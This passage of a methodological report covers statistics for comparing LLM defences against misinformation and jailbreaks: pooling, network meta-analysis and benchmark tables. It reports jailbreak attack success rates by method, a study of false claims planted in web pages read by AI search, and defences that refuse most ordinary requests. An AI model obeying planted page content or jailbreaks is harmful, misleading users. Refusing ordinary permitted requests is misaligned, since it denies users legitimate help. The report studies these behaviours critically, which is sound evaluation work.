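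Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy of 52.5% against 35.4%, which is an odds ratio of 2.0. This ratio and the 1.35 cover different tasks, and the rare-disease review includes several kinds of augmentation besides retrieval, so the gap between the two ratios doesn't measure confounding. Still, the 1.35 is the better guide to what adding retrieval does. Questions that are easy for a system with retrieval are usually easy for its baseline too, so differences in difficulty between studies largely cancel out.

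Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, apply the same principle within one study of questions about oral cancer guidelines. They treat a comparison between different models, with average scores of 3.80 and 2.83, as descriptive. They base their causal claims on the smaller gain of 0.64 from adding retrieval to the same model.

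The neurology study contains both kinds of comparison. It tested GPT-4o with and without a document collection, so the rise from 60% to 87% is a fair measure of what the collection added. The study's other retrieval system, a Llama model with access to the web, was correct on 67% of responses, but the researchers didn't test that model without the web. Comparing it with the other Llama models, which scored 36% and 37%, would mix the effect of retrieval with the effect of a much larger model.

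The effect still varies when it is measured within each study. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, retrieval improved the accuracy of every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the most accurate without retrieval and fell from 51% to 49% with it. The odds ratio for that model is 0.92, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4o in the neurology study. Both are outside the interval of 1.19 to 1.53, but they don't contradict it because the interval is for the average effect, not for individual systems.

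*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) suggests that the average may also depend on which documents the system can search. The study tested several models on seven medical question sets with several document collections. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the average score was 18.6 without retrieval, 18.1 with one collection and 17.6 with another. The first collection raised the score on four question sets and lowered it on three, with changes ranging from −3.1 to +2.2 points. A pooled estimate near zero would be correct for this model but would hide that retrieval helped on some question sets and hurt on others.

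None of these results transfers directly to misinformation defences, because the studies count correct answers, and a system that abstains more often can give fewer correct answers and also fewer false ones. The neurology study graded responses as correct, inaccurate or incorrect, and the share of incorrect responses fell from 12% to 4%. Reviewers studying false answers would need to decide whether to count the "inaccurate" responses as false.

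### When not to pool

Some reviewers choose not to pool results. One review of retrieval systems, which covered studies up to May 2025, did no meta-analysis because the designs and metrics differed too much. Deeks and colleagues consider this a legitimate choice and warn that an average can mislead, particularly when studies find effects in opposite directions. For example, if a defence improves answers to everyday questions but worsens answers about medicine, a pooled odds ratio of 1.2 describes neither effect.

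In *Large language model use in clinical oncology*, Carl, Schramm and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 studies and fitted a random-effects model to those that reported a percentage of correct answers, but they called the result descriptive and ran no formal hypothesis tests. This caution was necessary because an average of some of the reviewed results would have no clear meaning. For example, GPT-3.5 was 97% accurate on 13 questions about cancer myths. In two tests on ten breast cancer cases each, its answers agreed with the doctors' treatment decisions 70% of the time in one and 16% in the other, but the two teams scored agreement differently.

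Carl and colleagues also write that they didn't assess the risk of bias because heterogeneity was high. High heterogeneity seems like a reason to do the assessment, since flawed studies could be one cause of it.

The best argument for pooling is that readers who see 20 results and no summary will make their own, usually by counting successes or remembering the largest number. A pooled estimate with a prediction interval at least shows how uncertain the summary is. But people may quote the estimate without its interval, as they quoted the 63% without its caveats, and the interval doesn't correct for a bias that all the studies share.

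McKenzie and Brennan describe several structured alternatives that need less from the data. Applied to the five-study example, they give:

| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median and range of effects | Odds ratio of 1.82, range 1.11 to 4.48 | What did studies typically find, and how far apart were they? |
| Count of directions | Five of five favour the defence (P = 0.06) | Is there any evidence of an effect? |
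| Combined P values | P far below 0.001 | Did the defence work in at least one study? |

The median gives every study the same weight, whether it used 50 questions or 5,000. With only five studies, counting the directions of effect can't reach the usual threshold for significance, even if all five agree. The combined P value is tiny here because of the study with the largest effect, which would make it tiny by itself. These methods also treat results as independent, so a reviewer still has to choose one result per paper.

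A forest plot shows each study's effect and confidence interval on its own line, and can be used with or without a pooled estimate. Grouping the lines by benchmark or underlying model, and ordering them by a characteristic chosen in advance, lets readers see patterns that an average would hide. For the rare-disease studies, a forest plot listing the four matched comparisons above the unmatched results would probably have been more useful than the two pooled percentages.

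Pooling results on misinformation defences makes sense when the studies have matching outcomes, scoring rules and comparators, each study tests the defence against its own baseline, and someone would use the average effect to make a decision. A review can report the pooled estimate even if the prediction interval includes harm, provided that it reports the interval too. With only two or three such studies, τ² is almost impossible to estimate, and listing the individual results is usually more honest than choosing a model that gives a narrow interval.

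## Comparing methods that were never tested side by side

Matched comparisons show how far a defence improves on its own baseline, but a developer choosing between two defences wants to know which is better. Often no study has tested both. An indirect comparison can then estimate which is better from studies that tested each defence against a shared baseline, usually the plain model.

On the log scale, the calculation is a subtraction. If d_A and d_B are the log odds ratios of methods A and B against the baseline:

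log odds ratio of A against B = d_A − d_B

variance = variance of d_A + variance of d_B

The hypothetical Studies A and B had odds ratios of 0.375 and 0.49, with standard errors of 0.144 and 0.393 on the log scale. Subtracting the logarithms gives −0.27, an odds ratio of 0.77 in favour of method A. The standard error of the difference is √(0.144² + 0.393²), or 0.42, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.74. Compared with method B, method A might cut the odds of a false answer by two-thirds or raise them by three-quarters, so we can't conclude that it is better. Even in the most favourable paired case, where neither method adds new errors, the interval would run from 0.47 to 1.24.

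An indirect comparison is less precise than a direct one because the variances of the comparisons it combines add up. If all the studies are equal in size and precision, a reviewer needs four times as many to match the precision of a direct comparison.

The result also depends on the scale. An indirect comparison using risk ratios shows the two methods tied, but one using risk differences puts method A ahead by 18 percentage points (interval 12 to 24), because the weak model in Study A had more errors to remove.

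The rates of false answers were 20% with method A and 2% with method B, so comparing the two defended systems without their baselines would make the odds of a false answer seem 12 times as high with method A. Most of that gap is the difference between the two models. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), the Cochrane guidance on this subject, tells reviewers not to pool single arms in this way, because it loses the benefit of comparing like with like inside each study.

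Pooled averages can mislead when models were tested on different exams. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reports pooled accuracies of 95.4% for GPT-o1 and 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1, based on two results each. Both of GPT-o1's results came from the US exam, while one of DeepSeek-R1's came from the Chinese exam, and models generally scored lower on exams in Chinese. After adjusting for exam and language, Kasagga and colleagues found that the two models had similar accuracy.

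### From a pair to a network

Network meta-analysis extends the same subtraction to many methods. The reviewer draws a graph in which each point is a method and each line joins two methods that at least one study compared directly. If studies compare A with the plain model, the plain model with B, and B with C, the reviewer can compare A with C by following that path and adding the variances of its steps. The reviewer can't compare two methods that have no path between them.

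A network of ten methods has 45 possible pairs, but the analysis only has to estimate nine effects, since the other 36 follow by subtraction. Where a pair has both direct and indirect evidence, the analysis combines them in a weighted average. The network should include the plain model, even if no developer would use it, because so many studies use it as their baseline. Medical reviewers include placebo for the same reason.

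These indirect comparisons depend on transitivity, which means that studies comparing different pairs of methods must be alike, on average, in everything else that changes the size of the effect. *Twenty years of network meta analysis* (Ades, 2024) lists transitivity as a later addition to three commonly stated assumptions (homogeneity, similarity and consistency), so readers will find several overlapping names for the same concern.

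### When the studies are not alike

Suppose Study A used an old small model, Study B used a recent one, and both methods work less well on the recent model. The odds ratios in the table are invented, except for the two tested ones, which match the studies.

| | Old small model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Method A against no defence | 0.375 (tested) | 0.70 (not tested) |
| Method B against no defence | 0.30 (not tested) | 0.49 (tested) |
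| Method A against method B | 1.25 | 1.43 |

Method B is better on both models, but the indirect comparison uses only the two tested cells and gives 0.77 in favour of method A.

Chaimani and colleagues suggest asking whether one could imagine a single trial that included every method. Such a trial is often hard to imagine for misinformation defences. Retraining requires access to a model's parameters, so outside researchers mostly test it on open models, which tend to be smaller, but they can test a prompt or a filter on any commercial system. A network that links these two groups of studies through "no defence" has the same defect as a cancer network in Chaimani and colleagues' guidance, which combines drugs suitable only for early-stage patients with one suitable only for later-stage patients.

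The "no defence" condition can differ between papers. Suppose two papers use the same model and questions. In one, the undefended model receives only the question and gives false answers to 40%. In the other, it also receives a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) telling it to be careful, and the rate is 30%. Each paper's defence lowers the rate to 20%, so the two defended systems perform equally well. But the odds ratios are 0.375 and 0.58, and the indirect comparison gives an odds ratio of 0.64 in favour of the defence tested against the model without the system prompt.

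Real prompts can have effects this large. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that told models they were under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. Applying the instruction to every question raised the models' estimated tendency to refuse harmful requests by a median of 1.69 on a log-odds scale. If the log-odds of refusing a particular request rise by the same amount, the odds become about 5.4 times as high. The experiment measured refusals rather than false answers, but many published defences have smaller effects.

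The remedy is to give each baseline its own node. The two defences then have no path between them until someone compares the two prompts on the same model. In this example, the odds ratio for the careful prompt against the bare question would be 0.64. Multiplying 0.58 by 0.64 gives about 0.375, the other defence's result, so the false lead disappears. The comparison needs only two runs of a benchmark and no new method.

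To find other differences, a reviewer can list the models, question types, judges and abstention rules behind each line of the graph and check whether they are similar. This check covers only features that the papers report and the reviewer thinks to list.

### Checking direct against indirect evidence

When studies form a closed loop, the reviewer can test whether direct and indirect evidence agree. Suppose a third study compares methods A and B directly and finds an odds ratio of 1.20, with a standard error of 0.25 on the log scale. This result favours method B, whereas the indirect estimate of 0.77 favoured method A. The reviewer measures the disagreement as the difference between the two log odds ratios, and adds their variances to get the variance of that difference. Converted back to a ratio, the difference is 1.57, with an interval from 0.60 to 4.08. The interval includes 1, so the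 disagreement is not statistically significant. The weighted average of the two estimates is 1.07 (0.70 to 1.62).

Passing this test is weak reassurance, since the interval also includes a fourfold disagreement. Chaimani and colleagues warn that such tests have low power. For many defences, the test isn't possible, because every paper compares its own method only with the plain model, which makes the graph a star with no loops.

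Medical researchers have already used network meta-analysis to compare language models. *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 168 studies, 105 of them on exam-style questions with fixed answers. In the network for those 105 studies, direct and indirect evidence disagreed significantly for three pairs. Two of these pairs included the node "people", which probably combines groups with different training, much as "no defence" combines different prompts.

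The ranking gives a stronger reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues score each system from 0 (certain to rank last) to 1 (certain to rank first). GPT-4o came first with 0.92, which is plausible. But GPT-3 scored 0.77, above Claude 3 Opus at 0.74 and far above its successor, GPT-3.5, at 0.43. Few people who have used these models would accept that order. The most likely explanation is that GPT-3 entered the network through a few studies that differ from the rest, although the published ranking alone can't confirm this. A network of defences could produce equally odd results, and readers would find them harder to spot because they know the methods less well.

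### Averaging scores and averaging ranks

Many papers and leaderboards simply average each system's results across benchmarks. Even when every system has been tested on every benchmark, the winner can depend on what is averaged. The table gives invented false-answer rates for three defences on one model.

| | No defence | Defence X | Defence Y | Defence Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 60% | 30% | 45% | 48% |
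| Benchmark 2 | 20% | 19% | 15% | 16% |
| Benchmark 3 | 20% | 19% | 15% | 16% |
| Benchmark 4 | 4% | 3.8% | 3% | 1% |
| Average false-answer rate | 26% | **18.0%** | 19.5% | 20.3% |
| Average rank | | 2.5 | **1.5** | 2.0 |
| Average relative reduction | | 16% | 25% | **34%** |

Defence X has the best average rate because Benchmark 1 has the most errors to remove, though X does very little on the other benchmarks. Defence Z has the best average relative reduction because of Benchmark 4, where it prevents false answers to only 3% of questions. Defence Y is never far behind and has the best average rank.

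The average rate suits a service whose questions come equally from the four benchmarks. Ranks prevent one benchmark with a wide spread of scores from deciding the result, but they treat a lead of 1 point like a lead of 15. They also depend on which other methods are in the table. Adding three weak defences that beat Y on Benchmark 4 and lost to both Y and Z everywhere else would put Z ahead of Y, even though neither method's scores had changed, because Y's average rank would worsen to 2.25 while Z's stayed at 2.0.

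Missing results make a plain average more misleading. If X had results only for Benchmarks 2 and 4, its average rate would be 11.4%, far better than the others, because the average would leave out the hard test. Published defences are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks, so this problem affects most tables compiled from papers.

An average also gives extra weight to whatever several benchmarks have in common. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that two tests of refusing harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, ranked models nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.89. Both had a strong negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on the first two tests and lower on the third, so its average rises.

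### Latent-ability models

A latent-ability model tries to solve the problem of missing results by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely cited measure of AI progress. Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

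C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

An invented example shows how this links separate tests. System 1 scored 60% on an easy benchmark, System 2 scored 40% on a hard one, and System 3 took both, scoring 80% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0, System 3's capability is the log odds of 80%, or 1.39. Its 30% score on the hard benchmark implies a difficulty of 2.23 for that benchmark. System 1's capability is therefore 0.41 and System 2's is 1.83, so System 2 is stronger despite its lower score, and the model predicts that it would score about 86% on the easy benchmark.

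The third system plays the same role here as the shared baseline in an indirect comparison. If the slopes are equal, the two methods use the same arithmetic and both assume that the gap between two systems, in log odds, is the same on every benchmark.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both with one benchmark, WinoGrande. They kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks, because the method needs shared models to link the benchmarks. A looser rule gave similar estimates overall, but implausibly high or low ones for more models.

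Few defences would pass that filter, since a typical paper reports two or three benchmarks. If one group of papers used only medical tests and another only general trivia, with no system in both, the data could not show which group's defences performed better. The software would probably still print an answer, because the fit penalises large values, and that penalty produces a single estimate even when the data don't determine one.

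To include defences, an analyst would treat each combination of model and defence as a separate system. The defence's effect would be the combination's capability minus that of the plain model. Ho and colleagues left out similar combinations, such as models with software built around them for one coding benchmark. They reasoned that few of these have results on several benchmarks, and that heavy optimisation for one test would distort the estimates. Both reasons apply to many defences. They also kept the highest score when a model had results under several settings, which would be a poor choice for a baseline whose prompts vary.

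### What one dimension hides

The equation gives each system one number, although a defence often improves one kind of behaviour at the expense of another. Suppose a plain model scores 50% on a truthfulness test and 50% on a test of useful answers, and a defence that encourages abstention changes these scores to 62% and 38%. With equal slopes, the best-fitting capability does not change, so the defence appears to do nothing. If the analyst splits the truthfulness test into two halves and enters them separately, the same defence appears to help. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a benchmark in two practically doubles its weight.

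Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, propose giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. They fitted a similar model to 354 model configurations and entered some benchmarks more than once. The repeats moved each configuration by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights, and by 0.63 places with their weighting. The weighting made the ranking more stable but hardly changed how well it predicted results on held-out benchmarks. A single number would also still hide the trade-off.

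For benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' single number explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. They don't claim that it describes everything, and Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. An analyst of defences could likewise publish the gap between predicted and actual scores for each benchmark, which would reveal the trade-off in the example.

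A single dimension looks less defensible for safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory, which applies nearly the same equation to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. They fitted it separately to eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models, then looked for common factors in the results. One factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variation between models, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, so a combined safety score would be a poor measure of whether a model tells the truth.

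The factor names need some caution. The truthfulness factor is based on TruthfulQA and on Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their labels summarise statistical patterns and are not necessarily validated concepts, and they can't clearly decide between two factors and three. The factors also describe differences between models, not the effects of defences. A defence could still change truthfulness and refusals together, for example by making a model decline whenever it is unsure.

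Analysts who work with results for individual questions can place systems that answered different questions on the same scale. Splitting a test in two also makes no difference if the analyst fits all its questions together. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) describes a related method that chooses questions one at a time, based on earlier answers, on six safety benchmarks. Papers on defences would have to publish their results for each question before anyone could analyse them this way.

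A short shared test could connect papers that have no comparison in common, with little extra work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected 25 questions to measure truthfulness, and these predicted a model's full TruthfulQA score with a typical error of 5.2 points, compared with 6.5 for randomly chosen questions. That error is small enough to rank very different models, but too large to separate two defences whose gains differ by 3 points. The questions were also selected using models without added defences, so they may be less informative about models that have them.

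## Re-running the methods under one protocol

A short shared test would remove one difference between papers, and re-running all the methods removes most of the others. In a common-protocol test, one team takes defences from many papers and runs them on the same models and questions, with the same judge. The team can then compare every pair of methods directly, so it doesn't have to assume transitivity.

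### What the team keeps the same

A design for misinformation defences could have these parts:

- Models: several, of different sizes and from different developers. Every method runs on every model, except where it needs access that the developer doesn't give.
- Items: questions that nobody has published yet, with both true and false claims among them.
- Control: the undefended model, run with the same instructions as the defended ones.
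- Judge: one judge that can't see which method produced an answer, with human labels to check it on every method.
- Tuning budget: the same number of settings for every method and for the control, tried on separate questions.
- Samples: the same number of final answers per question. A method that drafts ten answers to produce one still gives one answer, but the team records the cost of all ten.
- Outcomes: false answers, abstentions, accuracy on ordinary tasks and cost, all measured on the same systems.
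- Publication: the result for each question, model, method and sample.

The team should write these choices down before it runs anything. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft practices for automated benchmarks use a similar order. They start with objectives and the choice of benchmarks, then cover running the tests, and end with analysis and reporting.

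Re-running the methods under one protocol is expensive. Ten defences and a control, each applied to six models, make 66 systems. With 1,000 questions and five answers to each, the team has to generate and judge 330,000 answers. Checking the judge on 200 answers from each system takes another 13,200 human labels, which may well cost more than the computing.

The list includes an equal tuning budget because identical settings can favour one method. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of safety prompt on several models. The first tells the model that it is a safe assistant, and the second tells it that its task is to give safe responses. Adding a few example conversations raised the share of safe replies by an average of 2.0 points with the first prompt and lowered it by 6.6 with the second.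 Adding the examples to both prompts would therefore shift the comparison by almost 9 points in favour of the first. Letting each prompt use its better setting would avoid this.

Publishing the result for every question takes comparatively little effort but is still uncommon. Ho and colleagues built their capability index from average scores because results for single questions weren't available for many benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses question-level results to look for faulty questions and to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to. Publishing these results would also give reviewers of defences the paired results they need to calculate a correct standard error.

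### Separating the method, the model and the question

With one row of data for each answer, an analyst can fit a multilevel model in which questions and language models take the place of papers:

log odds of a false answer = average + model + question + method + (method × model)

Suppose the average log odds of a false answer are −1.0, which is a rate of 27%. A weak model adds 0.5 and a hard question adds 1.0, so the log odds become 0.5 and the rate is 62%. A defence with an effect of −0.8 lowers that rate to 43%. For a strong model (−0.5) on an easy question (−1.0), the same defence lowers the rate from 8% to 4%. The defence changes the log odds by the same amount in both cases, but the rate falls by 20 points in the first and 4 points in the second.

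The last term allows a defence to work better on some models than others. If this defence works less well on the weak model, the term might add 0.6 there, and the rate would fall only from 62% to 57%. The analyst can add a similar term for method and question to find out whether a defence helps with only some topics.

Analysts usually assume that question difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution and estimate its spread, because estimating 1,000 difficulties separately would use up much of the data. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which tests the effect of web search and other conditions on the same prompts, models each prompt's difficulty this way and reports the effects as odds ratios.

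The model also shows why asking more questions can't make up for testing too few language models. Suppose a defence's effect varies between language models with a standard deviation of 0.6. If a team tests three language models, the average effect has a standard error of at least 0.35, however many questions the team asks. With 12 language models, the minimum is 0.17.

NIST's analysis of 22 models applied this approach to models and questions, not to defences. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) set out the method in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, and NIST's *New Report* summarises it. They distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Generalised accuracy has wider confidence intervals because the test questions are only a sample of that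 wider set, so two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A claim that one defence is better than another is nearly always about generalised accuracy.

The multilevel model is more precise than simple averages but needs more assumptions about the data. It can also split the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The models in one comparison scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks. In the task about simple tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. They were less consistent on each question in the task that asks whether an argument is valid.

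That difference matters a lot for defences. One form of self-checking asks a model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. This does nothing if the model always fails on the same 17% of questions. But if it has a 17% chance of failing on each valid-or-invalid question, the most common of five independent answers is wrong only about 4% of the time. Readers can't tell which case applies from the 83% accuracy alone.

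### One defence against 19 attacks

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 defences against 19 attack methods, using 342 harmful requests in 12 categories. One category is fabricated content, but most of the requests have little to do with misinformation. The results are still useful because they show how much a ranking of defences can depend on the attack.

The table gives attack success rates for five of the defences, with the attacks under the paper's labels. The in-context defence puts examples of safe replies in the prompt. (Its usual abbreviation is ICD, which this report has already used for two unrelated methods.)

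| Defence | Morpheus | DRA | PAIR | Cipher | Average of all 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 78% | 74% | 17% | 51% |
| RA-LLM | 5% | 6% | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| In-context defence | 5% | 1% | 34% | 4% | 15% |
| Prompt Guard | 50% | 24% | 1% | 1% | 22% |
| SelfReminder | 59% | 1% | 42% | 4% | 23% |
| C-advipo | 1% | 55% | 26% | 1% | 25% |

Of the 29 defences, C-advipo performs best against Morpheus and worst against DRA. SelfReminder ties for first against DRA and ranks 27th against Morpheus. If each rate comes from all 342 requests, its standard error is at most 2.7 points, so chance can't explain these reversals. Two papers that tested C-advipo, one only against Morpheus and the other only against DRA, could reach opposite conclusions and both be accurate.

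RA-LLM has the lowest average rate, but it ties for last place against the Cipher attack, where its rate is the same as with no defence. The average also treats the 19 attacks as equally likely. A real adversary would find out which attack works and use that one, so a defence's highest rate may be a better guide than its average. RA-LLM's highest rate is 52%, against the LAA attack.

This test has three weaknesses. First, all the defence results come from one 2023 model, Vicuna-7B, although the undefended tests cover 14 models. Second, the requests are all harmful, so a defence that refused everything would score 0% throughout. Third, the results depend heavily on the judge. When Chen and colleagues had 19 judges score the undefended model's replies, the success rate for PAIR ranged from 2% to 98%. The undefended rates in the table match the averages of those 19 judges, but the results section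 on defences doesn't name its judge. Comparing two defences is therefore safer than comparing a defence with the top row.

### Planted misinformation on 247 queries

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, September 2026) is much closer to the subject, since it studied false claims in web pages that AI search systems read. GEO, or generative engine optimisation, is writing a page so that such systems are more likely to use it. Honest publishers do this too, so a good defence has to block false pages without blocking optimised true ones.

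Each of the 247 queries comes with five web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one of the five in two ways. One version improved the presentation and kept the facts, and the other made the same kind of changes but added a false claim. The researchers then ran three open models with each version of the page in turn (original, truthful rewrite and false rewrite), keeping the other four pages unchanged. The truthful rewrite is a sham attack that separates the effect of the false claim from the effect of better presentation.

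Claude Opus 4.6 scored each answer, giving 1 point if the answer asserted the false claim, half a point if it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 if it was correct. The "attack success rate" is the average of these points, not a share of answers. On a sample of 150 answers, Claude agreed with two human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

The next table shows the average over the three models for the defences that filter passages before the model reads them. The accuracy column covers the original pages and the truthful rewrites. Quality is the judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of the relevance, completeness and clarity of answers under attack.

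| Defence | Attack score | Blocked, original page | Blocked, truthful rewrite | Blocked, false rewrite | Change in accuracy | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | | | | | 4.49 |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% | −0.2 points | 4.37 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | +0.1 points | 4.38 |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 10.3% | +0.2 points | 4.48 |

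Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3, both general safety filters, have very few false positives because they block almost nothing, true or false. C-GEO Guard, which the researchers trained themselves, nearly halves the attack score with no measurable loss of accuracy or quality, but it blocks about 2% of harmless passages.

The fourth defence, NeMo Self-Check, has the model check whether its answer agrees with the pages it read. With Llama 4 Scout, the attack score fell from 54.7% to 0.4%, but the system also refused 98.4% of answers when there was no attack, and accuracy on the original pages fell from 82.4% to 1.8%. With Qwen 3.5, the system refused 12 answers without an attack and 8 with one. It isn't surprising that the attack didn't increase refusals, since an answer that repeats a planted claim agrees with the page that contains it.

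According to the abstract, the three existing defences achieved a reduction of at most 5.7%. That figure excludes NeMo, which achieved 9.1% on the two models where it was usable. On the same two models, Llama Guard 3 achieved 8.2% and Granite Guardian 6.4%. All three reductions are small, so the conclusion still holds, but 5.7% and 9.1% come from different sets of models and shouldn't be compared.

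The 47.6% reduction for C-GEO Guard is harder to interpret because Zheng and colleagues trained it on rewrites from the same process that produced the test, though from other queries, while the general filters had no such training. They also tried it on pages that GPT 5.5 had rewritten. With the original instructions, the reduction was 60.4%, but accuracy on the truthful rewrites fell from 86.8% to 82.6%. With newly written instructions, the reduction was 32.0%, which is probably the best estimate of the reduction against an attacker who works independently. Zheng and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector.

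The published detail also shows that, with Llama 4 Scout, Granite Guardian made the outcome worse on 74 queries and better on 57, which an average would not show. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Granite Guardian sometimes removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim. This is plausible, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When one risk falls and another rises

A defence can reduce the risk it targets and still make a model worse in some way that its developers never measured. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for this in 32 defended models. They made 18 by applying six defences to three models, and the defences' developers had released the other 14. Each defence targeted safety, fairness or privacy, and they measured how it changed the risks in the other two areas.

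Each defended model and its undefended version were run five times with matching random seeds. Excluding comparisons where the starting risk was close to zero left 166. The other risk rose significantly in 83, fell significantly in 45, and showed no clear change in 38. If the defences had no side effects, a 5% threshold would produce about eight significant results by chance.

Whether a defence raised or lowered other risks depended on its type. In the models the researchers made themselves, fairness defences raised other risks 22 times and lowered them 8 times, while safety defences raised them 9 times and lowered them 17 times. General ability hardly changed, with scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, falling by at most 2.4 points, so a team that checked only for lost ability would have missed most of these effects.

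How a side effect is measured also matters. One released version of Mistral, trained to forget harmful content, was no more likely than before to answer direct requests for private information. But an attack that tries to extract email addresses from the training data succeeded 60% more often on it.

Any retraining might have such effects. To check, Meng and colleagues took four cases where a defence had raised a risk, by 20% to 56%, and retrained the same models on school mathematics with a similar amount of training. The mathematics training lowered the risk in two cases and raised it in the other two, by 10% and 20%. So retraining itself may explain some of the increase, but not most of it.

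The five runs in this study differ only in their random seeds, so a "significant" result shows only that a benchmark score changed on these particular prompts. The change may not appear on other prompts, and it can be small, as with one significant relative fall of 1.9%. The nine risks don't include misinformation, so whether defences against false answers have comparable effects remains to be tested.

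### Showing trade-offs without a single score

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* tests 11 defences on unsafe requests, ordinary requests and five tests of ability, and counts the tokens that each defence adds. A developer could combine these results into one score, but which defence scored highest would depend on the weight given to each result.

An alternative is to list the methods that no other method beats. One method beats another if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. The table does this for Mistral-7B with three outcomes: unsafe requests accepted, ordinary requests fully refused, and the average change in accuracy on the five tests.

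| Defence | Unsafe accepted | Ordinary refused | Accuracy change | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 0 | |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | −25.7 points | |
| PriorityGoal | 10.6% | 0.0% | −13.9 | |
| LlamaGuard | 25.5% | 2.0% | −8.6 | |
| Self-Exam | 25.6% | 3.5% | −0.2 | |
| Self-Reminder | 27.8% | 0.4% | −3.0 | |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 2.8% | −22.4 | PriorityGoal |
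| Retokenization | 25.5% | 29.0% | −21.3 | PriorityGoal |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | −4.1 | Self-Exam |
| PPL | 27.5% | 43.3% | −0.3 | Self-Exam |
| In-context defence | 35.0% | 3.5% | −0.1 | No defence |
| Self-Paraphrase | 31.2% | 2.0% | −24.1 | No defence |

Six of the 12 options remain, including using no defence. The choice between them depends on what the developer cares about. Self-Defend blocks nearly all unsafe requests but also refuses two-thirds of ordinary ones. PriorityGoal blocks fewer unsafe requests and refuses no ordinary ones, but it lowers accuracy by 14 points. Developers can rule out the in-context defence and Self-Paraphrase on this model without agreeing on how to weight these measures.

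Small differences can put a method on the list or take it off. LlamaGuard would have dropped off if it had accepted 28.0% of unsafe requests instead of 25.5%, a difference of about five requests. PPL is missing because its accuracy is about 0.02 points below Self-Exam's. The published percentages also fit smaller samples than the paper states, about 200 unsafe requests and 250 ordinary ones rather than 250 and 1,000. With results for each question, an analyst could resample the questions many times, remake the list each time, and report how often each method appears on it.

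Adding an outcome tends to lengthen the list of unbeaten methods. If computation were a fourth outcome, PPL would return to the list, because it adds almost none. It only checks whether the wording of a request is improbable, while Self-Exam has the model review its answers. SmoothLLM, which answers several altered copies of each request, raised delay and energy use by more than 400% on Llama 3.1 8B. With four or five outcomes, nearly every method may be unbeaten, so the team should choose a few outcomes beforehand.

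Looking at all the outcomes together also changes the paper's recommendation of simple rules such as PPL, which it calls often the safest default for a general-purpose assistant because they preserve accuracy and add little overhead. PPL fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary requests on all six models, compared with 2% to 3% without a defence, and few users would accept that. The problem probably didn't show up in the accuracy tests because exam questions use more predictable wording than people do in conversation.

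The list for Mistral doesn't apply to other models. PriorityGoal lowers the acceptance rate for unsafe requests from 28% to 11% on Mistral, but raises it from 7.5% to 25.6% on Llama 3.1 8B, where it also lowers accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 81% to 8%.

### Control or coverage

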